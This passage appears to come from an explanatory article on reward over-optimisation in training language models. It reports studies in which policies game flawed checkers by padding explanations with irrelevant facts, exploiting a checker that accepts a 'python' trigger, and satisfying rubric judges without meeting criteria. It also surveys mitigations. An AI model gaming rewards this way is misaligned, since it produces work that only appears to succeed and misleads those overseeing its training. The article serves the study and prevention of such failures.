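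A recent experiment avoids the weakness of the gold model. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, had a model with 4 billion parameters explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. The program has 124,416 possible inputs, few enough to compute exactly which facts determine each decision, so the true reward for an explanation is known. One proxy checked only whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalise irrelevant facts.

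| Training reward | Proxy reward at the end | True reward at the start | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | – | 0.731 | 0.871 |
| Cited facts are sufficient | 0.940 | 0.731 | 0.667 |
| Decision is correct | 1.000 | 0.731 | 0.714 |

The second model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when three decided the matter. The third model almost always named the right decision, so in 137 of 150 training steps every answer received the same reward, which left the model little to exploit or learn. The harm from the sufficiency proxy appeared in all ten replication runs and was statistically clear in seven, but its size varied.

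How often a checker errs matters less than whether the policy can trigger the errors, according to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies. If a checker accepts a fraction a of wrong answers at random and rejects a fraction b of right ones, the average reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

Random errors in the reward narrow the average gap between the rewards for correct and incorrect answers. This weakens the training signal but does not change its direction as long as the gap stays positive. In one study, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions cut the gap to a fifth, yet the model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with correct rewards. Another model collapsed with 30% reversed, so not every model tolerates such errors. In a different study, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing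 a "python" trigger, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. The difference between random and systematic reward errors resembles that between random noise and a directed attack on a classifier.

### What reduces over-optimisation

A better judge helps most directly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions, using a language model as the judge to check each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger models reviewed the criteria that the judge newly credited the policy with satisfying. During medical training, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with a weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter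 of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving.

A strong judge could not make up for an incomplete list of criteria. Models judging with the list rated the trained policy above the original one, while those judging without it did the reverse. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

Early stopping needs a signal other than the reward, which was still rising at or near the end of every run. Mahmoud and colleagues propose one that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the criteria, let it write an answer, and measure how much less probable that answer becomes when they hide the criteria. This difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the three reviewers' scores.

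The checker's records cannot show which accepted answers are wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* by comparing two cases in which the checker accepts the same answers. The answers are all correct in one case and some are wrong in the other, but training produces identical records in both. Suppose acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%. The reward rises by 20 points, but the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 54% to 48%. Moya et al. therefore audit some accepted answers for correctness and use the results to adjust training. In their experiments, this reduced wrong accepted answers and increased correct ones.

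### Two errors that need different tests

A reward model's own overfitting shows up on held-out comparisons of ordinary answers. If people compared two answers only once, repeated training passes can make the model nearly certain of that one judgement, just as long training made the digit classifier overconfident. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) addresses this by updating the labels during training with the reward model's own predicted probabilities. Rare comparisons then change the scores very little, which also makes the scores less exploitable in later optimisation.

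Over-optimisation of the policy can be detected only by judging the answers it has learned to write. It can happen when the reward model has hardly overfitted, as with the flaw that appears once in 10,000 answers, or when there is no sample to overfit, as in the simulated worlds. An overfitted reward model may do little damage if the policy stays close to its starting point.

The two problems also call for different data. In the opening example, another 10,000 comparisons of ordinary answers would include about two of the worthless answers that the reward model overrates. If the developers instead selected 100 answers, each scored highest by the reward model out of 10,000, and had people compare them with ordinary ones, about 63 of the comparisons would expose the flaw.
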